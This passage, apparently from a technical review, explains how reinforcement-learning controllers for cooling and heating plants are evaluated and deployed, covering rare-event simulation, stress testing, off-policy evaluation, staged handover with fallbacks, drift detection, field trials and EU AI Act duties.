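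*On the Optimal Importance Process for Piecewise Deterministic Markov Process* (Chraibi, Dutfoy and colleagues, 2017) tested this combination for the French utility EDF, on a simulated system with three components that can break down and be repaired. In 100 million ordinary runs, the estimated probability of failure was 0.0000129. Importance sampling was about 7,000 times as efficient, so it could match that precision with the effort of roughly 14,000 ordinary runs. The system used fixed automatic controls, and a learned policy may fail in less predictable ways.

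The method is harder to use with many random inputs, because the weights multiply across all of them. Betge, Droste and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Assessment of Electricity Distribution Network Adequacy with the Cross-Entropy Method*, recommend their version for rare overloads of equipment that serves few customers.

The method can also miss a whole type of failure. If a plant can fail in a heatwave or through a broken pump, and the first runs happen to include only heatwaves, later rounds simulate more and more heatwaves. The final estimate then omits pump failures, and its standard error does not reflect the omission. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that estimates become less stable when there are several separate failure regions. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) searches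 for all the regions before fitting g, and keeps g from becoming too narrow. A simpler precaution is to draw 10% of the runs from the unaltered simulation, which also limits every weight to 10.

#### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a second reinforcement-learning agent controls the disturbances and tries to make the agent under test fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) defines the goal as finding the most likely path from a starting state to a failure. At each step, the second agent receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. These rewards sum to the logarithm of the path's probability, so the failure path with the highest total reward is also the most probable one.

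Suppose each step in a cooling plant is normal with probability 0.9, unusually hot with probability 0.09, or has a sensor fault with probability 0.01. Three hot steps in a row cause a violation, and so does a sensor fault followed by two normal steps. The hot path has probability 0.0007 and a total log probability of −7.2, and the fault path has probability 0.0081 and a total log probability of −4.8. The second agent should therefore learn to produce the fault path, which is 11 times as likely as the hot path.

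The agent also needs guidance before it finds its first failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the usual solution, which is to subtract the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failure, from the reward when a run ends without one. If this penalty is too small, the agent can learn to avoid failures. In the example, three normal steps that end 2 °F below the limit score −0.3 − 2 = −2.3, which is better than any failure. The agent would learn not to disturb the plant unless the engineer multiplied the miss distance by more than 2.25.

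*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a simulated ship with a collision-avoidance system. The second agent steers several other ships and tries to cause a collision. Its reward discourages abrupt changes of course, because a collision that no real crew would cause is weak evidence about the system's safety. The agent has no access to the internals of the simulated components, which may be a manufacturer's secret, so its network remembers earlier observations. Sitorus and colleagues report that the trained agent still worked when they replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version, so an operator could reuse such a tester after an update.

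A stress test produces examples of failure but no violation rate, and finding no failures does not bound the rate the way clean days do. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. The number of failures found can also mislead, according to *DreamTest* (2026), because some tests count failures recorded during training that the final agent no longer has, and some start from known failures and find them again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns each case with the final agent and counts only new failures.

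### Estimating from another controller's logs

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would do from data recorded under an old one. It needs no simulator and puts the plant at no risk. The basic method gives each logged episode an *importance weight*, the product over all steps of

(probability of the logged action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy)

The average of weight × return estimates the new policy's return, and the average of weight × constraint cost estimates its constraint cost. The calculation does not need the plant's transition probabilities, because they are the same under both policies and cancel out.

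Suppose the old policy takes a certain action with probability 0.5 at each step and the new one takes it with probability 0.9. A step with that action has a weight of 1.8, and any other step has a weight of 0.2. Over 20 steps, the path that takes the action every time has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. The old policy follows this path about once in a million runs (0.5²⁰), but the new policy follows it in 12% of runs (0.9²⁰). A thousand logs from the old policy will almost certainly not contain the path, so the estimate will omit that 12%, but if the path does appear, its weight will dominate the average.

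The weights have a true average of 1 and a variance of 1.64²⁰ − 1, or about 19,800. To estimate even that average with a standard error of 0.1, an engineer needs about two million logs. With five-minute steps, each log lasts 100 minutes, so collecting them would take nearly 400 years. The variance grows exponentially with the number of steps, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls the *curse of horizon*.

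#### Model-based and doubly robust estimates

The engineer can avoid the weights with a *model-based estimate*, by fitting a model of the plant to the logs and simulating the new policy in it. The result varies less, but it is wrong wherever the model is wrong. A new policy tends to choose sequences of actions outside the model's data. *Counter-Dyna* (2026), a study of building control, found its learned model less accurate for such sequences, although the model still captured the building's general behaviour.

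A model-based study may also report no violations because its method rules them out. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) replays a year of data-centre logs in ten-minute intervals and calculates how much energy small changes to the settings would have saved. It reports zero breaches of its limits because the search includes only actions that the model predicts to be safe, so this result is not evidence about the violation rate of the real plant.

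A *doubly robust estimate* starts from a model and uses the logs to correct it. For a single decision, it is the average of

(model's prediction for the new policy) + weight × (logged result − model's prediction for the logged action)

Suppose action A uses 46 kWh and action B uses 50, but the model predicts 47 for A. The old policy picks each action half of the time, and the new one picks A 90% of the time. The model's estimate for the new policy is 0.9 × 47 + 0.1 × 50 = 47.3 kWh. Half of the logs contain A, with a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and an error of 46 − 47 = −1 kWh, so the average correction is 0.5 × 1.8 × (−1) = −0.9 kWh. Adding this to the estimate gives 46.4 kWh, the true value. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero and the result is still correct. The weights also multiply an error of 1 kWh instead of a total of 46, which reduces the variance.

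Long episodes remain difficult if the weights multiply over every step. For plants that meet the Markov assumption, an estimator can instead weight each step by the ratio of how often the two policies reach that state and take that action. Rawat reports that the lowest achievable variance then grows polynomially with episode length instead of exponentially. In the 20-step example, if earlier actions had no effect on later states, each step would need only its own weight, with a variance of 0.64.

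#### High-confidence lower bounds

Before a trial, an operator may want a figure that the new policy will exceed with 95% confidence. Rawat describes a method that works when returns are never negative. The engineer chooses a cap c before looking at the data and reduces any weighted return above c to c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also one on the true return. For n independent episodes, a standard bound is

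capped average − c × √(ln(20) / 2n)

Violation rates are a hard case for this method. Let an episode's return be 1 if it is clean and 0 if it contains a violation. Even if the new policy in the 20-step example never breaks a limit, a cap of 10 gives a capped average of only about 0.10, because most of the policy's behaviour has weights above the cap. With 10,000 logs, the subtracted term is 0.12, so the lower bound is below zero and the data do not show that even one episode in a hundred would be clean. A cap of 1,000 raises the average to 0.52 but makes the subtracted term 100 times as large. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes high-confidence evaluation as still relatively underdeveloped and proposes model-based confidence intervals for problems with finitely many states and actions.

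#### Logs from deterministic controllers

All these weights require *overlap*, meaning that the old policy must sometimes take every action that the new one might take. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) also requires that a logged action has the same effect as it would if someone had chosen it deliberately. Suppose operators switch off a spare generator only after a factory calls to say it is closing early, and the log does not record the calls. Switching off then looks safer in the log than it would be for an agent with no information about the factory.

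A controller with fixed rules, like the old one in Luo and colleagues' cooling plants, takes one action in each state, so its logs provide no overlap with a policy that acts differently. If the old rule always sets 44 °F in some state and the new policy sets 45 °F, calculating the weight for the new action would require dividing by zero, and more years of the same logs would not help. A model can still estimate the violation rate, but that estimate rests on the model's assumptions rather than recorded results.

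Recent remedies apply only partly to physical plants. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) handles deterministic logs from systems that rank items for users by using the randomness in what people click, but a chiller has no equivalent source of randomness. It also cites work that combines logs from several countries or hospitals, and an owner of many similar buildings with different rules could try something like this. *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies* (2024) evaluates a deterministic new policy but still assumes some randomness in the old one.

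The alternative is to add a little randomness to the old controller before collecting the logs. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to choose that randomness when the system must also perform well during logging. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a data-collecting policy that satisfies safety constraints and gives estimates with lower variance than running the new policy itself.

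In a cooling plant, the controller could choose 43, 44 or 45 °F with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, if all three are safe. To evaluate 15 minutes at 45 °F, an engineer needs a log with three consecutive five-minute steps at that temperature. Such a run occurs about once every three or four days if the controller draws a new temperature at every step, and about ten times a day if it holds each temperature for 15 minutes.

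## Trials on real plants and the handover of control

A policy that does well in simulations and on old logs may still fail on the plant, so operators hand over control in stages and keep the old controller ready to take over again. Few projects get that far. Wang and Hong's 2020 review, *Reinforcement Learning for Building Controls*, found that only 11% of applications were in real buildings, and that figure counts a three-day test the same as a year of operation.

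Trials have become longer since then, but they are still rare. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, knew of only four earlier peer-reviewed trials in homes, which together lasted 43 days. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, found that very few studies of industrial plants had gone beyond simulation.

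### Five stages and the test for each

The table sets out a sensible order that combines the practice of the projects in this section with the checks that earlier steps require.

| Stage | What the agent does | Test before the next stage | What the stage cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline checks | Runs in a simulator or on logs | Keeps its limits on unseen days, including days with faults | Errors in the simulator or the logs |
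| Hardware tests | Controls a small rig with real sensors | Keeps its limits through load changes and lost signals | Behaviour at full scale |
| Shadow operation | Calculates commands from live data, but the old controller runs the plant | Commands arrive on time and in range, and engineers can explain large disagreements | The results of the agent's own actions |
| Limited control | Runs some of the equipment, with a fallback controller ready | No broken hard limits and few takeovers by the fallback | Rare events, and the effect of running everything |
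| Full control | Runs all the equipment it was designed for | None, but monitoring continues | Rare events, until they happen |

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, followed much of this order at a large commercial data centre in China. They trained policies on the old controller's logs, then chose the best by using off-policy evaluation and inspecting the commands each policy proposed. The operator first let the agent run four of the 11 air-cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them.

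The team also built a test rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Seven controllers each ran it for six hours at low, medium and high load, with a limit of 22 °C instead of the data centre's 25 °C. Two of the learning methods saved energy but let the air get too warm, and the rig revealed this without putting customers' servers at risk. However, the rig's cooling unit had its own compressor and took a temperature setpoint, whereas the agent in the data centre sets fan speeds and chilled-water valves. The rig therefore tested the learning method but not the commands that the agent would later send.

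### Shadow operation in a hotel

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides every five minutes how far to open the chilled-water valves in a hotel's cooling units. The software runs on a small computer in the building. Since 19 September 2026 it has run in shadow mode on 104 units, so none of its commands has reached a valve.

The exported records used for training showed the fans of the small room units as always on, but the first live readings showed them off 23% of the time. The policy had never trained on some of these units, and it tended to swing their valves between extremes. Software tests also found a labelling fault in which 78 of the 104 units reported the agent as active while the program was still withholding its commands. The reverse fault would be dangerous on a working plant, because staff would believe the old controller was in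 charge when the agent was.

Shadow operation cannot show whether the agent's actions work. If the agent proposes opening a valve to 60% and the old controller sets 40%, the next temperature reading reflects the 40%. The agent's next decision therefore responds to conditions that the old controller created.

The hotel's safety rules strengthen this effect because they limit each command to within ten percentage points of the last one carried out, whichever controller issued it. Suppose the old controller holds a valve at 50% and the agent always wants it further closed. While the agent runs in shadow mode, its command never falls below 40%, which looks like a modest disagreement. Once the agent takes control, each step starts from its own last command, so the valve could close completely in about an hour, even with a rule that holds each new position for three steps.

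Ali and colleagues therefore use several measures to judge a candidate policy before it takes control. One is the typical difference between its commands and those of the old controller. A policy that copied the old controller would score perfectly, so this measure can reveal erratic behaviour but not improvement. Another counts how many of the disagreements of at least five percentage points go in the physically sensible direction, such as opening the valve further when a room is too warm. The team concludes that such tests can show that an agent is fit to replace the old controller, but only a trial in control can show that it outperforms the old one.

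### Promotion, fallback and override

The same controller follows written rules for moving each unit between shadow mode and control. After a unit has spent at least five hours in shadow mode, the software may move it to control if its predicted violation rate is below 40%. An operator may move it to control at any time. If the measured violation rate reaches 60%, the software returns the unit to shadow mode.

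These thresholds make sense only for comfort. In an earlier simulation of one unit, comfort violations fell from 57.4% to 42.3% under the agent, so violations are evidently common and minor. For a hard limit, one violation should end the agent's control. Five hours covers only 60 decisions and may not include a hot afternoon. An engineer who adopts such a rule could require a minimum range of weather and load as well as a minimum time.

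The gap between 40% and 60% stops a unit from switching back and forth. Lademann and colleagues describe a fallback without such a gap in the high-temperature heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. There, the agent's commands override fixed rules in the plant's logic controller, an industrial computer. In production, the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank must stay between 45 and 85 °C. If it leaves this range, the fixed rules take over until it returns, and then the agent resumes.

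Suppose a poor policy lets the tank cool to 44.9 °C. The rules heat it to 45.1 °C, control returns to the agent, and the tank cools again. The plant could repeat this all night without the temperature falling far below the limit. To prevent this, engineers can require a fuller recovery before the agent returns, such as an hour above 50 °C, and keep the agent out after a third takeover until someone has found the cause.

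Operators also need a manual override that works even when the agent's computer has crashed, so the switch belongs in the logic controller or the building management system, not in the agent's software. If the agent sends nothing for a few steps, the old controller should take over automatically. In the Darmstadt factory, the local controls for pumps, valves and water temperature keep running whichever controller is active, so a handover changes their targets but not how they regulate the equipment.

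An override can also corrupt what the agent learns. Mulayim and colleagues point out that if a network fault blocks a command but the log records it as carried out, the agent credits the command with a result it did not cause. The same happens when a technician changes a setting by hand. The software should read each setting back from the equipment and learn only from the command that the plant received.

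### Detecting drift

A policy can become unsafe after a successful trial if the sensors, the plant or the agent changes. Engineers can detect many of these changes by comparing each reading with a prediction. The hotel system's forecaster predicts the next temperature for every unit. In tests on three months of records, its average error was 0.37 °C for the large air-handling units and 0.11 °C for the small room units, so a lasting error of 1 °C would stand out.

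Small drifts are easier to see if the errors accumulate. A common method keeps a running total:

S ← max(0, S + e − k)

where e is the day's average difference between measurement and prediction, and k is an allowance for normal variation. With k = 0.1 °C and an alarm at S = 2, a sensor that starts to read 0.3 °C too high triggers the alarm on the tenth day. One that jumps by 1.5 °C triggers it on the second. A second total with the sign of e reversed catches sensors that read too low.

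A forecaster that keeps learning can hide slow sensor drift. The hotel's forecaster updates itself every five minutes, so if a sensor drifts by a few hundredths of a degree a day, the predictions drift with it and the prediction error stays small. Operators can detect the drift by comparing the forecaster with a frozen copy or by checking the sensors against a calibrated instrument. Ali and colleagues list drift monitoring among their future work.

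The agent itself drifted in the house that Mulayim and colleagues studied. It adjusted its model of the house every night. One number in the model, the effect of sunshine on indoor temperature, fell below zero, as if sunshine cooled the house. The researchers suggest that this happened because the agent did not try actions that would have taught it more about the house, and because the thermostat often did not carry out the agent's plans as expected. The agent still saved energy, so its performance alone did not reveal the fault. Checking each learned number against a fixed physical range would have caught it.

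Plants also change through upgrades and new electricity tariffs. Lademann and colleagues note that such changes may require a new simulator and a retrained agent. Zhan and colleagues propose collecting new logs every few months and retraining on them. A retrained policy is a new policy, so it should go through at least the offline and shadow stages again.

### Measuring savings without a second plant

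A plant can run only one controller at a time, so nobody can observe what the other would have used that day. The simplest remedy is to alternate them daily. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller then runs on every day of the week once a fortnight. Ali and colleagues plan a pilot of this kind.

Alternating controllers daily can give misleading results if one day affects the next. Suppose the agent and the old controller would each use 1,000 kWh a day if they ran alone, but the agent leaves the building slightly warm at midnight and so postpones 50 kWh of cooling to the next morning. On alternating days, the old controller has to do this cooling, so the meters show 950 kWh for the agent and 1,050 kWh for the old controller. The agent appears to save 9.5%, although it would use as much energy as the old controller if each ran alone. Engineers can alternate by week instead,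 or leave the hours after each switch out of the comparison.

The alternative is a *counterfactual baseline*, a statistical model that estimates what the old controller would have used in the same weather:

saving = estimated use under the old controller − measured use

Ali and colleagues built a model for a second hotel, fitting it only to days when the old controller was in control. Its most important inputs are humidity and how far the day's average temperature exceeds 20.25 °C. Over a 46-day period not used for fitting, its predicted total was within 0.07% of the metered total.

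The same model failed the team's test for bias on another period, when its error was 7.85% and the limit was 5%. An error of this size can hide an 8% saving or make one appear where there is none. In December 2025 the hotel had started using much more energy than a year earlier in comparable weather, for reasons unrelated to any agent. When the researchers refitted the model to a longer history, its error in total energy use fell from 6.05% to 1.38% on a test period used for both versions.

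They also calculated how long the pilot must last. With their model's typical daily error of 8.6% and the correlation between neighbouring days, a standard formula for energy audits reduces to roughly

relative uncertainty = 0.26 / (F × √m)

for a saving F after m days, at 68% confidence. A saving of 10% after 27 days has a relative uncertainty of 50%, so the true value probably lies between 5% and 15%. A saving of 5% needs about four times as long for the same relative precision. At the more usual 95% confidence, even the 10% saving takes about 15 weeks, which is longer than most published trials.

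### The data centre: 2,000 hours

Zhan and colleagues ran their agent between January and December 2024 in two server rooms that host a video-sharing website. Every five minutes, the agent set the fan speed and valve opening of each unit it controlled. The main limit was 25 °C for the cold air in front of the servers, and the agent's reward included a penalty for exceeding it. The software sent each unit the average of the agent's last five commands. This smoothing protects the equipment but slows the response. If the agent's command for a fan jumps from 40% to 90%, the fan reaches 90% only after 20 minutes.

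The researchers report no violation of any safety or operating limit in more than 2,000 hours, and savings of 14–21% compared with the existing PID loops. They measured these savings as the fall in the energy the air-cooling units used per unit of energy the servers used. In room B, this ratio fell from about 6.0% to 4.85% when the agent ran all ten units.

The percentage excludes the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply the cold water. In room B, the agent saved energy equal to 1.2% of what the servers used. Zhan and colleagues say that cooling typically takes 30–40% of a data centre's energy. If the servers used all the rest, the saving would be about 2–3% of total cooling energy. The agent also opened the valves slightly more than the PID loops did, which could in principle shift work to the chillers. The water pumps' speed and the temperature of the incoming water stayed stable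 around two handovers, so there is no sign of such a shift, but neither reading measures the chillers' energy use.

The highest savings, 21% in room A and 20% in room B, come from autumn tests of 24 and 55 hours in which the agent ran all the units. These savings are relative to PID loops measured on two days in May. In a fairer test, the agent controlled four units in room B for two weeks in June, and the PID loops controlled them for the next two weeks. The agent used less energy at every level of server load.

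For much of the trial, PID loops still controlled most of the units in each room and could compensate for a mistake by the agent. The clean record is therefore weaker evidence about an agent that runs a whole room. Even at face value, 2,000 hours without a violation is about 83 days, which is consistent with a violation rate of up to 3.5% a day. The PID loops were also a weak baseline. Each regulated its own unit independently, and some fans ran at a nearly constant speed for long periods. A coordinated set of conventional rules might have achieved part of the saving.

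### The house with a 17 °C floor

Mulayim and colleagues compared a learning agent with model predictive control in an occupied house in Indiana. Each controller chose a thermostat setpoint every hour for a heat pump with electric backup heating. The occupants wanted 18 °C at night and 20 °C by day. A fixed rule rejected any setpoint below 17 °C from either controller. The rule limited only the setpoint, so the rooms could still get colder than 17 °C if the heat pump failed.

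Each controller ran for about a month, MPC in early 2023 and the agent in early 2025. To compare different winters, the researchers fitted a line to the daily energy use under each controller:

energy = β × (outdoor temperature − x₀)

where x₀ is the outdoor temperature at which the line reaches zero, here 9.8 °C. The slope β was −5.25 kWh per degree with a constant setpoint and −4.14 with the agent, so a day at 0 °C takes about 51 kWh in the first case and 41 kWh in the second. Because x₀ is the same for both, the relative saving is 1 − 4.14/5.25, or 21%, at any temperature.

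| | Constant setpoint | MPC | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature as well | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of dissatisfied people | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The agent's saving in the second row is less than half that in the first, because the agent saved energy partly by keeping the house colder. The differences between the agent and MPC are not statistically significant in either row. Even after a month, the range for the agent's 20.9% saving runs from 2.6% to 38.4%. The baseline was a thermostat with a constant setpoint, so a programmable thermostat that lowered the temperature at night would also have saved energy.

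The occupants reported discomfort three times while the agent was in control. The first report came on the second day, when the agent had let the house get too cold, and the agent then learned to give comfort more weight. The house was at 18 °C on the other two occasions. The temperature never fell below the agent's minimum, so a count of violations would have been zero even though the occupants were cold.

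Failures of the network and the measuring system interrupted the agent five times, for about seven days in total. Each repair took half a day to two days of work. The researchers estimate that a new house would need about six days of engineering for the agent and nine for MPC, and that even one day of this work can cost as much as several years of energy savings.

### The factory where the agent did worse than the rules

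The Darmstadt heating network has two gas engines that produce heat and electricity, a boiler, and a heat store that the agent can charge or discharge. The agent trained with PPO in a simulator and chose an action every three minutes. The researchers then compared it with the factory's fixed rules over 90 simulated days and three real days.

| | Rules, simulated | Agent, simulated | Rules, real | Agent, real |
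|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The agent outperformed the rules on all four measures in the simulator. In the factory, operating costs were 4% higher with the agent than with the rules, and the water fell short of its target temperature by three times as much. The plant kept running, and the researchers describe its operation as stable. Three days are too few to trust the cost difference, but the temperature shortfall is large.

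The team had calibrated the simulator with real data, and over a two-day check its totals for electricity and gas were within 6% and 5% of the measurements. This check did not predict the failure, probably because total energy can match while the temperature in a tank is wrong from hour to hour. Engineers should therefore validate a simulator on the quantities that the limits apply to. Another warning sign was that several calibrated values ended up at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests an error in the model or the measurements.

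Lademann and colleagues trace other difficulties to how they set up the learning problem. Each heat store had only three temperature sensors, so the agent could not tell exactly how much heat was left. It also received no forecasts of demand or prices. To keep operation stable, the researchers reduced each machine's continuous setpoint to two fixed values, which also removed options that might have saved money.

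Delayed rewards are a further problem, because a heat store pays off when prices change over the day. With three-minute steps, a reward one day ahead keeps half its weight only if the discount factor is about 0.9986. The agent never learned to exploit price changes. In both the simulator and the factory, it constantly switched the heat store between charging and discharging and left the second engine off. The researchers warn that operators may not accept a controller that behaves so differently from the rules they know, even if it performs well.

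### Which deployment claims have a public source

The best-known claim in this field dates from 2016, when DeepMind announced that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by up to 40%. The announcement describes neural networks that predict efficiency, temperature and pressure, but it does not describe a reinforcement-learning algorithm or give enough data to check the result. Some people cite the 40% as a success of reinforcement learning, which the announcement does not support.

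| Claim | Public source | Reinforcement learning in control? |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centre, up to 40% (2016) | Company announcement | Not shown |
| Google server floor (2018) | Paper by Lazic and colleagues | Yes by its own description, though others class it as MPC |
| Two commercial cooling plants, about 9% and 13% (2022) | Paper by Luo and colleagues | Yes |
| Data centre in China, 14–21% | Paper by Zhan and colleagues | Yes, for the air-cooling units |
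| Hotel valves | Paper by Ali and colleagues | Not yet, because the agent runs in shadow |

Whether the second row counts as reinforcement learning depends on the definition. Lazic and colleagues put model predictive control (MPC) in their title but present the work as reinforcement learning, because the controller learns its model from data. The agent in the Indiana house also solves an MPC problem every hour and learns the problem's parameters. Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between the two methods blurry. For safety, the label matters less than which parts of the controller can change after installation.

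The trial by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, in the third row, has the most detailed public account of limits and failures, including the miscalibrated sensor and the conflicting constraints that returned control to the old rules. Its savings of 9% and 13% are lower than the 2016 figure but much better documented.

In all these cases, the people who reported the result had also built the controller. Four co-authors of the Chinese study worked for a company that helped fund it. Ali and colleagues list five earlier learned controllers for heating and cooling, including the one tested with Trane, and find that none had its savings verified under a formal protocol. Self-reported results can be correct, but a team can choose which periods to compare, and a company has little reason to publish a failed trial. The Darmstadt study is valuable partly because it reports a loss.

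None of the trials lasted long enough to show how an agent handles a rare event, such as a pump failure during a heatwave. Rather than wait for one, engineers can cause faults deliberately during limited control, with staff present and the old controller ready. They can disconnect a sensor, block a command or cut the network link, and record how long the plant takes to return to a safe condition.

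### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these systems, including AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 3 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. Recital 55 describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

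A learned alarm or shield in an electricity network fits both descriptions. An agent that only trims fan speeds in a server room probably fits neither, if independent controls prevent overheating. An agent that dispatches generators is harder to classify, because its failure could endanger people but the grid may also be unable to run without it. This entry does not mention warehouses, although AI used as a safety component of a machine can fall under separate product rules.

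High-risk systems need risk management, automatic logs, and evidence of accuracy and robustness. A person must be able to interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state. For a cooling plant, that means returning to the old controller, since switching the plant off would be dangerous. Providers must also monitor their systems in use and report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

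These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Engineers who need a technical standard usually start from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, which was written with conventional software in mind. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report, addresses artificial intelligence directly, but it offers guidance and sets no requirements that a product can be certified against. Among other arrangements, it covers placing a conventional safety function around equipment that an AI system controls. A fallback controller in a plant's own logic controller works this way.
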